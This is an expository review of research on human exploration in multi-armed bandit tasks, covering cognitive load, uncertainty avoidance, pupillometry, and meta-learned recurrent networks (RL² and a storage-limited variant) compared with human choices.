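Different kinds of mental load push people towards different habits. Rushed players repeated their choices more, but in *Lose-Shift Responding in Humans Is Promoted by Increased Cognitive Load*, people who counted backwards in threes while playing became more likely to switch after a loss, though each group had only eight people. Both habits take little thought, so a theory that predicts only that load makes behaviour simpler would fit either result.

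### Avoiding uncertainty with no reward to chase

In a bandit task, people may avoid an uncertain arm only because they want the points from a better-known one. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* removed this motive by paying people nothing while they explored. The 194 participants played up to 22 rounds over four online sessions. Each round had four tables with two decks of cards on each, and every card was one of two colours. On each turn, participants saw two of the tables, picked one, and turned over a card from one of its decks. After at least ten turns, a test began without warning. Participants then learned which colour was valuable, said which deck on each table had more of it, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

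The researchers measured a player's uncertainty about a table as the entropy of a belief. If p is the probability that the first deck has more of a given colour,

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H is 0 for someone who is certain and 0.69 nats for someone who has no idea, so the total for two tables can't exceed 1.39 nats. When the total was below about 1.28 nats, people tended to choose the table they knew less about. The total was above that point on 21.6% of turns, and on those turns people strongly preferred the table they knew more about.

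The researchers interpret this as a way to save effort. When people know almost nothing about either table, it's hard to compare how uncertain they are about each, and building on what they already know may be easier. General noise can't explain the pattern, because it could only have flattened the preference for uncertainty. Choices did become more random when people hadn't visited the tables for a while and had probably forgotten some of the cards, as we'd expect if this kind of difficulty simply impaired their choices.

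The evidence that avoidance speeds up decisions without harming learning is weaker than the study's summary suggests. The researchers couldn't compare speeds directly, because high total uncertainty also makes a choice harder. Instead, they showed that people chose quickly when they returned to the table they had visited more recently, and that those who did this often also tended to avoid uncertainty more. People who avoided uncertainty more scored slightly better on the tests, mainly because good learners both approached uncertainty when the total was low and avoided it when the total was high. But among people with the same tendency to approach, those who avoided more scored worse (b = −0.83, 95% interval −1.28 to −0.40). A pilot with 62 people did not find this relationship.

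A rival explanation is that people wanted to finish a comparison they had started. One card reveals little about a table, because the test is about the difference between its two decks. The instructions stressed that participants had to sample both. Under the study's Bayesian model, a player who has seen one card is two-thirds sure which deck has more of that card's color, which gives an H of 0.637 nats. Two tables with one card each have a total H of 1.27 nats, just below the point where behavior changed. One such table and one untouched table have a total of 1.33, just above it. The turning point therefore falls almost exactly where a player has to choose between starting on a new table and going back to one with a single card.

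Going back is also slightly more informative about the answer in that case. A first card from the untouched table reduces H from 0.693 to 0.637, a gain of 0.057 nats. If the player returns to the other table and draws from its unseen deck, the card is equally likely to be either colour. A card of the same colour as the first would return H to 0.693, while one of the other colour would reduce it to 0.451. The average is 0.572, so the expected gain is 0.065 nats. A player with unlimited resources who looked one card ahead would therefore also go back, even though that table has less uncertainty.

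This can't explain every turn above 1.28 nats, since players could also be very unsure about a table after several balanced draws. The researchers controlled for a general habit of returning to recent tables and found that players still avoided the more uncertain table, but that adjustment doesn't distinguish habit from a wish to see the second deck. The effort-saving explanation becomes much stronger if people also avoid the more uncertain table after sampling both decks at each table.

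### Response times and pupil size

Researchers can also look for signs of effort in response times, without adding a load. With unlimited time, Wu and colleagues' participants took longer when they chose a relatively uncertain arm and when total uncertainty was high. They were faster when they chose an arm with high expected payoffs and little uncertainty. The researchers also fitted a model in which evidence for each arm builds up until one arm reaches a threshold, and found that it built up more slowly for uncertain arms. These results support the assumption that dealing with uncertainty takes time, although earlier work with two arms had found faster choices when one arm was much more uncertain than the other. Uncertainty slowed people less under time pressure, but the 400-millisecond limit left them little room to slow down.

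In the study with four tables, people who deliberated longer also did better on the tests. Thinking about what to explore therefore seems to be both slow and useful, and it must be both for there to be a trade-off. But more motivated people might both think longer and learn more, which would also explain the result. Response time is also only an indirect sign of calculation.

Pupils widen with mental effort, but also with arousal and surprise. Barkay, Gabay and Hertz measured the pupils of 35 people just before the first free choice in the horizon task (*Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors*, 2026). They counted choosing the lower-value option as exploring. Pupils were slightly larger when people explored, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.086). When people chose the higher-value option, their pupils were larger if it was their only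 free choice (p = 0.025) and also if the two options had similar values (p = 0.021). Neither factor had a significant effect when people chose the lower-value option.

The researchers had predicted larger pupils when a careful choice mattered more, and the results for higher-value choices fit this. They explained the lack of an effect in exploratory choices as an efficient saving of effort, because exploring in this task is easy and mistakes have small consequences. But they analysed the two kinds of choice separately, and a significant effect in only one doesn't show that the two effects differ. Comparing the published coefficients for the two kinds of choice gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference in the effect of the value gap and about 0.54 for the difference in the effect of the horizon.

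Their explanation also seems to conflict with the experiments on load, which suggest that directed exploration takes more effort than exploitation. Both could be true, since past payoffs stayed on the screen in the pupil experiment but not in Cogliati Dezza and colleagues' game. Barkay and colleagues themselves call pupil size an indirect measure of arousal, so it is an even less direct measure of how much computation someone has done.

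### Adjustment or impairment?

The clearest successful prediction is that people do less directed exploration when time is short. Directed exploration also falls under memory load, which agrees with this prediction, although Cogliati Dezza and colleagues set out to test a different theory. Brown and colleagues predicted that people would explore less in larger games, but that prediction doesn't require a mental limit. The evidence on random exploration is less helpful, because none of the experiments cleanly separates it from error.

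Researchers gave other findings a resource-rational explanation only after observing them. The switch from approaching to avoiding uncertainty first appeared in the 62-person pilot. The larger study confirmed it in a new sample whose size the researchers had fixed in advance, so the pattern is well supported. But no resource-rational calculation had predicted a switch near 1.28 nats, and the researchers say they don't know which mental limit causes it.

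Most of these results are hard to explain as noise alone and much easier to explain as a selective impairment, in which people under load still want information but can no longer keep track of where to find it. The best evidence for adjustment comes from the students who explored less when past outcomes disappeared, because they also tended to exploit more, but each student made very few choices.

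A better test would combine mental load with higher stakes. Higher stakes should restore some exploration if participants are exploring less to save effort, but not if they have lost track of what they know or are already using all their capacity. None of these experiments combined the two, and several gave participants course credit or a fixed payment regardless of their score.

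## Simulation: agents that learn to explore under a limit on description length

The experiments on mental load could change people's resources only roughly, and they couldn't show which strategy was best under each load. With an artificial agent, a researcher can set the limit, train the agent to earn as much as possible within it, and then look at how it explores. Binz and Schulz did this with neural networks that play the two-arm game. Their method, RR-RL² ("resource-rational RL²"), adds a limit on storage to an earlier method called RL².

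### How RL² works

Reinforcement learning means improving behavior by trial and error so as to earn more reward. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used one reinforcement-learning algorithm to find another, which explains the name. The algorithm to be found takes the form of a recurrent neural network. Such a network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it carries over from one step to the next, and weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it combines this state with new input. For the two-arm game, training would go as follows:

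1. The computer draws a new game, with a true average payoff for each arm. The network never receives these averages.
2. Before each choice, the network takes in its previous choice and payoff, updates its hidden state, and outputs a probability for each arm. The computer picks an arm with those probabilities.
3. After a batch of games, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that choices that led to more reward than expected become more likely.
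4. The computer clears the hidden state, draws new games and repeats the process, often millions of times.
5. Training stops, and the weights stay fixed from then on.

The finished network can still learn. A reward of 8 from the first arm, for example, changes the hidden state and therefore the next choice. The weights contain a learning algorithm, which stores what it has learned about the current game in the hidden state. Researchers call this kind of training across many tasks meta-learning. The training includes no information bonus or other rule for exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the need to explore implicit, because the network gets more total reward if it quickly identifies the kind of task it faces.

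Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed strategies in bandit tasks where each payoff was 0 or 1. Average total rewards over 1,000 games included these:

| Game | Gittins index | UCB | Thompson sampling | Pure exploitation | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 rounds | 6.6 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 rounds | 82.8 | 82.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 rounds | 463.7 | 457.6 | 427.2 | 402.8 | 438.9 |

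RL² could beat the Gittins index in the shorter games because the index is optimal only for endless games with discounting, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. In the largest game, RL² fell well short of the index. But when the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the index, it earned as much as the index did, so the network could have held a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found. Similarly, a researcher using RR-RL² might blame the storage limit for a shortfall that comes from imperfect training.

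Short games pose another difficulty. In the first row of the table, pure exploitation earned as much over ten rounds as the Gittins index did, so a network trained on such games has little to gain from exploring well.

### Why the network approaches the Bayes-optimal policy

Training pushes the network towards the answers Bayes' rule gives, although none of these steps uses the rule. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why. Across all the training games in which the first pull of the first arm paid 8, the arm's true average would vary, but the mean of those averages would be 7.27, the figure that Bayes' rule gives. A network trained to predict the arm's next payoff with the smallest squared error would therefore learn to output 7.27 without calculating a posterior belief.

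The argument extends to choices. Two games with the same history of choices and payoffs look identical to the network, so it must respond to both in the same way. The best response is the one that does best on average across all the games that could have produced that history, weighted by how often they do. In symbols, with θ for the weights, ω for a game and H for the number of choices, training tries to

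maximise over θ: average over games ω of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H | ω, θ]

The Bayes-optimal policy maximises the same average over all possible policies. The trained network is Bayes-optimal if it can represent that policy and training finds it. Ortega and colleagues call the assumption that training succeeds very strong, since success depends on the network's memory, the optimisation method and the complexity of the tasks.

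Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a network to do Thompson sampling. The network learns to predict the choices of an expert who knows each arm's true average, instead of learning to maximize reward. After a single payoff of 8 from the first arm, that arm is the better one in 76% of games, so the network would learn to pick it 76% of the time. Matching this probability does not increase reward, so if a network trained on reward behaves like Thompson sampling, something other than reward must explain it.

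Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, each with 20 rounds. They trained ten networks per task. In the bandit tasks, the networks earned almost the same reward as a player who followed the Gittins index.

The researchers also trained another network to translate the agents' hidden states into the statistics that a Bayesian player would keep, such as counts of successes and failures. The translated states led to nearly the same performance. Translating the statistics into hidden states was less accurate. The researchers suspect that the agents' networks store more than they need, for example by keeping different records of "heads, tails" and "tails, heads", which a Bayesian would treat alike.

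This is good evidence that meta-learning can find a near-optimal policy in small games, but it has gaps. Mikulik and colleagues judged similarity in the bandit tasks by reward, because several policies can be equally good, so they would have missed differences in choice that barely affected reward. When a game has a fixed last round, their benchmark also only approximates the optimum. Even untrained networks' hidden states translated well, since a large random network tends to give every history its own state. Good translation is therefore weak evidence that training produced Bayesian calculations.

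For larger problems, training isn't guaranteed to find the optimum. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, know of no theorem that says it will, and they mention a reported case in which it didn't. Even an agent that reached the optimum would differ from people. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), agents trained in this way maximize only average reward, whereas people dislike ambiguity and respond to risk. Limiting the network's storage doesn't add these preferences, so RR-RL² has no direct way to represent a person who avoids an uncertain arm because they dislike the uncertainty.

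### Does reward alone produce exploration?

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions under which an agent trained only on reward should explore. The same task must recur often enough for information to be useful, the agent must remember past outcomes, and training must credit a choice with rewards that come later. They tested the conditions by removing them one at a time.

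Their agent was a transformer, a network that reads a window of recent input instead of carrying a hidden state. It played games with three arms whose payoffs were 0 or 1. After each choice, the game ended with probability 1/n and a new one began, so games lasted n choices on average. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is always choosing the best arm, the agent scored 0.70 when n was 30, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. Its score fell to 0.33 when n was 3 and to 0.04 when n was 1. Shrinking the window from 1,024 to 32 units of input lowered the score from 0.70 to about zero.

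The scores that Rentschler and Roberts measure can't establish their conclusion that recurrence and memory are both necessary for exploration. When every game lasts one choice, no strategy can beat chance, so an agent would score near zero whether or not it explored. An agent that forgets what it finds will also score badly however much it explores. Simulations by Lange and Sprekeler (2020), which Binz and colleagues describe, are more informative because they show what agents do. Agents with short lifetimes settled for small rewards that were easy to find, while agents with long lifetimes explored.

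In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent to value only the immediate payoff. Surprisingly, it did about as well as before in the bandit task. They suggest that small differences in the transformer's input act like random draws from its beliefs, an effect they call "pseudo-Thompson sampling". In support, they show that the agent's choices varied a lot at first and became more consistent with experience.

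But a purely greedy player would show the same pattern. Before the first payoff, all three arms look equally good, so anything can determine which one the player chooses. Greedy players also often earn nearly as much as explorers in simple bandit tasks. In a harder task, where the agent had to cross a grid without falling into holes, removing credit for later rewards lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, as the original hypothesis predicted.

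The phrase "reward alone" also needs a qualification. The finished agent's way of choosing emerged from reward, but the agent didn't have to explore to obtain its training data, because Rentschler and Roberts trained it on records of completely random play.

### Limiting the information in the weights

Without a limit, RL² should approach the Bayes-optimal policy, which is a poor description of people. Binz and Schulz therefore restrict how much information the weights may contain. Instead of a single set of weights, training produces a probability distribution over weights, q(θ), and solves

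maximise over q: E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], subject to KL(q ‖ p) ≤ C

where p(θ) is a fixed prior distribution, chosen before training, and C is the limit in nats. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = average over θ drawn from q of ln[q(θ)/p(θ)]

The link with storage goes back to Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They controlled the amount of information in a weight by adding noise to it. If a network works equally well whether a weight is 0.9 or 1.1, the weight can be stored with few decimal places.

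The description length of a network can be calculated by imagining a sender who transmits it to a receiver who already knows the prior, p. The sender draws weights θ from q and encodes them with a code based on p, in which improbable weights need longer messages. This takes ln[1/p(θ)] nats, apart from a term for rounding. However, any draw from q would have served, so the sender can let a second message determine the draw. A receiver who knows q can then recover that message, which is ln[1/q(θ)] nats long, with the same rounding term. Subtracting the second length from the first and averaging over draws from q gives the KL divergence of q from p. This scheme is known as bits-back coding. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) shows how it allows the cost function of a Bayesian learning method to be interpreted as a code length.

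A single weight shows what the limit charges for. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves the weight to a mean m and a standard deviation s. Then

KL = ln(1/s) + (s² + m²)/2 − 1/2

For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the description length is 2.303 + 0.505 − 0.5, or about 2.31 nats (3.3 bits). Making the weight ten times as precise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, raises it to 4.61 nats. A weight left at the prior has a description length of zero, but it is pure noise.

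Binz and Schulz use a different prior, from *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015). It treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, so a weight is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10. The cost then depends only on the size of the noise relative to the weight. With α = (s/m)², and with the cost of a purely noisy weight set to zero, an approximation from *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives

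cost ≈ ½ ln(1 + 1/α) + 0.64 × [1 − S(1.87 + 1.49 ln α)]

where S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 now costs 2.94 nats, and so does one with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Under the normal prior, the second weight would cost 50 nats. The prior used for RR-RL² in effect charges for significant digits and ignores size.

This prior also makes it risky to read the nats literally. Its total probability is infinite, so the description length is defined only up to an additive constant. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) argues that the prior makes Bayesian inference ill-posed for networks of this kind. *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise* (2017) accepts that the prior is flawed but finds that, when the weights follow normal distributions, the description length is still meaningful apart from the constant.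 Binz and Schulz can therefore rank their networks and say how many nats separate them, but they can't say that a network at 1,000 nats contains ten times as much information as one at 100, because that ratio depends on where zero is set.

The storage limit is also theoretical, because the computer running RR-RL² stores an uncompressed mean and standard deviation for every weight, however tight the limit.

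### Training under the limit

The network has 128 gated recurrent units, and its recurrent connections alone contain 3 × 128 × 128 = 49,152 weights. Describing a weight with 10% noise takes 2.94 nats, so a limit of 100 nats allows only about 34 such weights, and a limit of 10,000 nats allows about 3,400. Most weights must therefore be very imprecise, and the network can work only if they are also small enough that their noise does little harm.

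For each game, the computer draws the arms' averages and then a set of weights from q. The network plays all ten rounds with those weights. Besides the choice probabilities, it outputs a prediction V of the reward still to come. After each payoff r, the computer calculates how much better things went than predicted:

surprise = r + next V − current V

Training changes the mean and spread of each weight to make a choice more likely if the surprise was positive and less likely if it was negative, and to correct the predictions.

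At every step, training penalizes the network for each nat of description length. A second adjustment enforces the limit by raising the penalty per nat while the network is above the limit and lowering it while the network is below.

Binz and Schulz trained each network on a million batches of 32 games, or 320 million choices, whereas a participant in Gershman's experiment made 200. Training stands in for whatever evolution, development and earlier experience have contributed to how people explore, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Binz and colleagues treat meta-learning mainly as a tool for constructing learning algorithms and study only the result of training, which leaves open how a person might arrive at the same strategy.

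All the networks had stopped improving by the end of training. They came close to their target description lengths, and those with looser limits earned more reward. These results are what the method should produce, but they don't prove that each network found the best strategy available under its limit.

### The strategies that emerge

Binz and Schulz trained networks with description-length limits from 1 to 10,000 nats, let them play, and fitted the hybrid model to the networks' choices as if the choices came from human participants.

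| Description length | Main influence on choices | Smaller influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 nats | Value difference, as in Boltzmann exploration, with noisy choices (average coefficient 0.15) | None reported |
| 100 to 1,000 nats | Value difference divided by total uncertainty, as in Thompson sampling, growing with the limit | Value difference (0.19) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 nats | The same, still growing | Relative uncertainty, as in UCB (0.23) |

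With very little storage, the networks mostly compare average payoffs. With more, they take account of how uncertain those averages are, and with more still they begin to favour the less familiar arm. The networks receive only past choices and payoffs, so they have to compute any measure of uncertainty from these. The simulations supply the derivation that the resource-rational argument lacked, because they show that under one specific limit, maximising reward produces mixtures of random and directed exploration, and that the mixture changes with capacity.

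A network with a tight limit on description length should prioritize computing a running average over measuring uncertainty. The average is useful on every choice, whereas a measure of uncertainty improves only some choices and doesn't help with the last one.

The coefficients are harder to interpret than the order because the hybrid model's three terms have different units, so a small coefficient can still have a large effect. After one pull of the first arm, relative uncertainty in the two-arm game is −6.98, and multiplying it by a coefficient of 0.23 gives −1.61. The Thompson sampling term contributes 0.70. A player who combined the two would pick the untried arm 82% of the time, compared with 24% for Thompson sampling alone. On this scale the UCB component would dominate the choice, although Binz and Schulz call it minor.

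This scale may be wrong. Binz and Schulz give the spread of the arms' averages as 10 and the spread of individual payoffs as 1. If these are variances, the game is the original one with every payoff divided by 3.16, and the same player would pick the untried arm about 42% of the time. If they are standard deviations, as the paper's other formulas suggest, individual payoffs were much less noisy than in the experiment, and a single pull would reveal an arm's average almost exactly. The numbers may also contain a misprint.

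The label "Thompson-like" can also mislead. Thompson sampling has a coefficient of 1 on the value difference divided by total uncertainty, and it picks the first arm 76% of the time in the example. A player with a coefficient of 3 would pick that arm 98% of the time. As the coefficient grows, choices respond to uncertainty in a similar way but become less random. Networks should change in this way as they approach the Bayes-optimal policy, which doesn't need to randomise. A regression with three terms will fit even a fixed rule as some mixture of the three strategies.

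Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, had earlier found a similar progression using a different method. They penalised the KL divergence at a fixed rate instead of capping it, and used a prior that favours networks with most weights close to zero. Their networks estimate the long-run value of each arm and always pick the one with the higher estimate. Under tight limits, choices depended mainly on the value difference. As the limit loosened, the networks earned more and their coefficients moved gradually towards those of a network with no limit.

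The agreement between the two studies suggests that the progression doesn't depend on a particular prior or training algorithm. This evidence is weaker than two independent studies would give, because Binz worked on both, and both used the same bandit task, the same kind of recurrent unit and noisy weights.

Binz and Endres also point out that increasing the penalty on each nat of description length is mathematically equivalent to assuming that the network has learned from less data. A tightly limited network can therefore represent someone with little storage or someone with little experience of similar games. Because the two interpretations are equivalent, a good match with a person's choices can't show which is correct. Binz and Endres leave distinguishing them to future work.

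### How much of the randomness is built in?

RR-RL² draws new network weights at random for each game, then draws each choice at random from the probabilities that the network outputs. Random choice may have emerged in training because it was useful, or it may only reflect the randomness built into the method.

The weights' randomness comes largely from the method. The KL term is lower when weights are noisier, as *Bayesian Sparsification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes for the same prior in other recurrent networks. At 100 nats, almost all of the roughly 50,000 weights must be very noisy, which makes the network's calculations noisy. Binz and Schulz's finding that networks with the least storage choose most erratically is therefore close to an assumption of the method. A different definition of storage could give a different result. For example, "always pull the arm with the higher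 average" is a very short instruction, and someone who follows it makes no random choices except to break ties.

Training can more easily remove the second source of randomness, the draw of each choice. The network can make its choices almost certain by enlarging the weights that feed into the output probabilities, and Binz and Schulz's prior doesn't penalize large weights. If choices remain variable under a tight limit, this is most likely because different draws of the weights favour different arms. The precursor supports this view. Binz and Endres's networks always pick the arm with the higher estimate and draw new weights only at the start of a game, so all the randomness comes from the weights, yet the progression of strategies looks similar.

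Within a game, this kind of noise also differs from Thompson sampling, which draws new values before every choice, so that an unlucky draw affects only one round. An unlucky set of weights lasts for all ten rounds and might, for example, make the network undervalue the second arm. The hybrid model can't distinguish the two kinds of noise because it pools choices from many games.

This argument doesn't address the role of uncertainty. The limit makes weights imprecise, but it doesn't cause the network to seek out an unfamiliar arm, and general noise can't produce a preference for that arm over one with a higher estimated value. The UCB component is therefore the best candidate for something the networks learned in training. It is less clear whether they learned the Thompson-like component. It would appear in networks that learned to rely more on the value difference as evidence accumulated,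 but also in networks whose internal noise happened to matter less later in the game.

A simple test, which Binz and Schulz do not report, would be to train the networks as before, fix every weight at its mean, and repeat the regression. Any variability that disappeared would have come from the noise in the weights. A second test, also unreported, would limit storage without adding noise, by allowing fewer weights or rounding them more coarsely.

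### Storage, running time and memory

Binz and colleagues follow the information theorist Thomas Cover in distinguishing an algorithm's algorithmic complexity, the space needed to store it, from its computational complexity, the resources needed to run it. RR-RL² limits only algorithmic complexity. A network limited to 1 nat and one limited to 10,000 nats both have 128 hidden units and carry out the same number of operations for each choice, including about 49,000 multiplications in the recurrent connections.

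RR-RL² therefore makes no prediction about response times. It makes predictions about mental load only if we assume that load temporarily reduces description length. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that people also have limited time and short-term memory, and hope that future models will combine these limits.

The limit on description length doesn't directly restrict short-term memory, because the record of the current game is in the hidden state rather than the weights. Noisy weights will probably make that record less accurate, though. Mikulik and colleagues limited short-term memory separately by training agents that received only a window of recent rounds as input. A short window greatly reduced performance. With a window as long as the game, performance recovered almost completely on some tasks but not on others, so the effect of a memory limit depends strongly on the task.

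Other researchers have limited computation inside a meta-learned model. Binz and colleagues describe work by Dasgupta and others (2020), who reduced the number of hidden units in a network trained to judge probabilities. With a single hidden unit, the network reproduced several human errors, including the neglect of base rates. Binz and colleagues also describe a model by Moskovitz and others (2022) that has two penalties, one for storing a simple default strategy and another for departing from it. This kind of model could be applied more naturally to mental load, because an experimenter could increase the penalty for departures without changing the stored default.

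Even as a measure of storage, description length depends on the language the algorithm is written in. A thousand nats is about 180 bytes, or roughly two lines of text, which is enough for a programmer to write a UCB rule for two arms. In RR-RL², a UCB component appears only from about 1,000 nats because a recurrent network has to approximate everything, including counting and division, with noisy weights. The point at which each strategy emerges depends on the kind of network and the prior. It would apply to people only if their brains need similar relative amounts of storage for the strategies, and the simulations can't show whether they do.

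## Model comparison: learned agents against hand-built strategies

The simulated networks learned to earn points rather than to imitate people, so they may not explore as people do. Binz and Schulz therefore tested how well the networks predict the choices of the 44 people who played Gershman's two-armed game, compared with Boltzmann exploration, UCB, Thompson sampling and the hybrid model. The hybrid was the main benchmark because it had best explained the choices in Gershman's original analysis, *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*.

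### How the models were scored

Each model assigns a probability to every choice a person might make. If it assigns 80% to the choice the person made, the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. For a model that always assigns 50%, the loss is 0.69 nats per choice. The log-likelihood, ln L, is the negative of the sum of these losses.

A model with more adjustable numbers usually fits better even if the extra numbers capture only luck. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for them:

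BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and n is the number of choices. Lower scores are better. Each person made 200 choices, so each parameter adds ln 200, or 5.3, to that person's score. An extra parameter therefore lowers the score only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than 2.65 nats.

The hybrid model has three fitted parameters per person, its three weights. RR-RL² has two. One is the limit C, which selects one of the trained networks. The other is a lapse rate, ε, the fraction of choices that the person is assumed to make by tossing a coin:

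P(first arm) = (1 − ε) × P(first arm under the network) + ε/2

The network's roughly 50,000 weights don't count as fitted parameters, because training on simulated games had fixed them before Binz and Schulz compared the networks with people.

RR-RL² had the best (lowest) total BIC of all the models, at 5562.63, compared with 6158.91 for the hybrid model. It was also the best model for 32 of the 44 people.

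To compare models for one person, Binz and Schulz assumed that all were equally likely beforehand. The probability of a model after seeing the person's choices is then proportional to exp(−BIC/2). From these probabilities they estimated how common each model is in the wider population. The exceedance probability (XP) is the probability that one model is more common than every other. A "protected" version allows for the possibility that all the models are equally common and that the differences in the sample are luck:

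protected XP = XP × (1 − P₀) + P₀/K

P₀ is the probability that all K models are equally common. With six models and a P₀ of 10%, an exceedance probability of 1 would give a protected exceedance probability of 0.92. The protected exceedance probability for RR-RL² was approximately 1.

That is strong evidence about which model best describes the most people, but not about the size of its lead. In a large enough sample, a model that best described 40% of people would also score close to 1 if each of the other five models best described 12%.

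### The size of the advantage

Binz and Schulz don't say how they combined the participants' scores into totals. Their formulas are for individual participants, so the totals are probably sums over participants. In that case, the penalty for the hybrid model's extra parameter is 44 × 5.3, or 233 points, which is 39% of the 596-point gap. The remaining 363 points correspond to 182 nats of log-likelihood, or 0.02 nats per choice over 8,800 choices.

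The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual choices was 73.3% for the hybrid model and 74.9% for RR-RL². If the totals instead came from one set of parameters shared by everyone, the BIC penalties would differ by only 9 points and RR-RL²'s advantage would be 0.03 nats per choice. Either way, RR-RL² predicts people's choices slightly better, and the BIC gap is large because this small advantage adds up over thousands of choices.

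The penalty also affects the count of 32 people. If RR-RL² and the hybrid model fitted someone's choices equally well, BIC would still favour RR-RL² by a factor of √200, or about 14 to 1, because it has one fewer parameter. BIC is meant to work this way, and a theory that needs fewer parameters deserves some credit, but the credit is fair only if RR-RL², with two parameters, is really less flexible than the hybrid model, with three.

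### What the limit adds

Binz and Schulz also tested RL² without a storage limit. This is their most useful control because, like RR-RL², it is a recurrent network that learned from the same distribution of games and has the same kind of lapse rate. RR-RL² fitted people's behaviour better, so neither a lapse rate nor a recurrent network is enough to explain its fit.

The result also counts against the simple theory that people play almost optimally but sometimes press a button at random. Such lapses would be equally likely whether the arms looked 1 point apart or 20, but people make more mistakes when the arms look similar. A nearly optimal network with a lapse rate cannot reproduce this pattern well.

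The storage limit may help RR-RL² mainly by adding a kind of error that RL² lacks. Noisy weights make a network's estimates imprecise, so it confuses similar arms more often than very different ones. Giving RL² a fitted temperature, as in Boltzmann exploration, would have a similar effect without limiting storage. If RL² with a temperature matched RR-RL², the comparison would support graded noise, but not the claim that people are short of storage. Binz and Schulz don't report this control. RR-RL² also has the advantage that they could fit each person with one of many limited networks, while RL² had no such range.

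### The 2019 comparison

Binz and Endres had already tested an earlier version of the idea on the same 44 people. They used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two models. For each person, they averaged the probability of the choices over six levels of constraint:

P(choices | limited networks) = (1/6) × sum over the six levels of P(choices | level)

Averaging the likelihood over the six levels penalizes flexibility. If only one level fits a person, the model class's log likelihood is up to ln 6, or 1.8 nats, lower than that level's.

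Twice the logarithm of the Bayes factor was 72.8 in favour of the networks over Thompson sampling, and 5391.4 over UCB. The whole dataset was about 6 × 10¹⁵ times as probable under the networks as under Thompson sampling, but this is a lead of only 36 nats, less than 1 nat per person or 0.004 nats per choice. Thompson sampling did remarkably well given that its pure form has no adjustable parameters.

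The lead over UCB is suspiciously large, at 0.31 nats per choice, or nearly half the loss from random guessing. A UCB rule with fitted weights could set its bonus to zero and choose by comparing values alone, so it is unlikely to do this badly. Binz and Endres describe the competing models as single, fixed strategies, so they probably set UCB's weights in advance. If so, the figure is weak evidence about whether people use an information bonus.

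They used a hybrid of directed and random exploration to describe people's strategies, but they did not compare the networks with it. They also compared the networks with a rule based on value alone, and found strong evidence for the networks in 42 of the 44 people. None of these comparisons shows that the networks beat the hybrid, which the 2022 study did include as a competitor.

In the earlier study, Binz and Endres labelled their levels of constraint from 256, the tightest, to 8,192, the loosest. Nine people were best described by level 512, nine by 1,024, twenty by 4,096 and six by 8,192. Nobody was best described by 2,048, and Binz and Endres couldn't explain why. If the levels form a smooth scale of mental resources, some people should fall in the middle. The gap may mean that the networks differ in accidental ways as well as in their level of constraint, and that in both studies these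 accidental differences partly determine which level fits a person best.

### Was it a fair contest?

Several features of the 2022 comparison favoured the networks. The first was the lapse rate, which the hand-built rules didn't have. Suppose that a player guesses on a tenth of choices and otherwise picks the first arm with probability Φ(0.3V). The arms differ by 2 points in half of the choices and by 20 in the other half. The player picks the better arm in 70% of the 2-point choices and 95% of the 20-point choices.

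A rule of the form Φ(wV) can't match the figures at both 2 and 20 points. A steep curve makes mistakes at 20 points almost impossible, so each one that happens adds heavily to the loss. The best compromise is a weight of about 0.09, which predicts only 57% at 2 points. Leaving out lapses increases this rule's loss by about 0.02 nats per choice, which equals the networks' advantage over the hybrid model. The hybrid's other terms might make this increase smaller in real data, but the hybrid should have had a lapse rate too. Adding one would have raised its penalty by 233 points, so the fit would have had to improve by more than that to justify it.

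The advantage may also come from the first choice of each game. The hybrid model gives each arm a probability of 50% because it has not yet learned anything about either one, so it loses 610 nats on these 880 choices regardless of what people choose. A network can prefer one side from the start, because this doesn't reduce its reward in training when the arms are equivalent. A person who usually starts on the left can then be matched with a network that does the same.

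A side preference would explain the networks' whole 182-nat lead over the hybrid model if people chose their favourite side first in 81% of games and the networks reproduced this exactly. A real match would be looser, but it could still explain an important part of the lead, and a preference for one button has nothing to do with exploration. Adding a side preference to the hybrid model, or leaving the first choice out of the comparison, would show how much of the lead comes from this preference.

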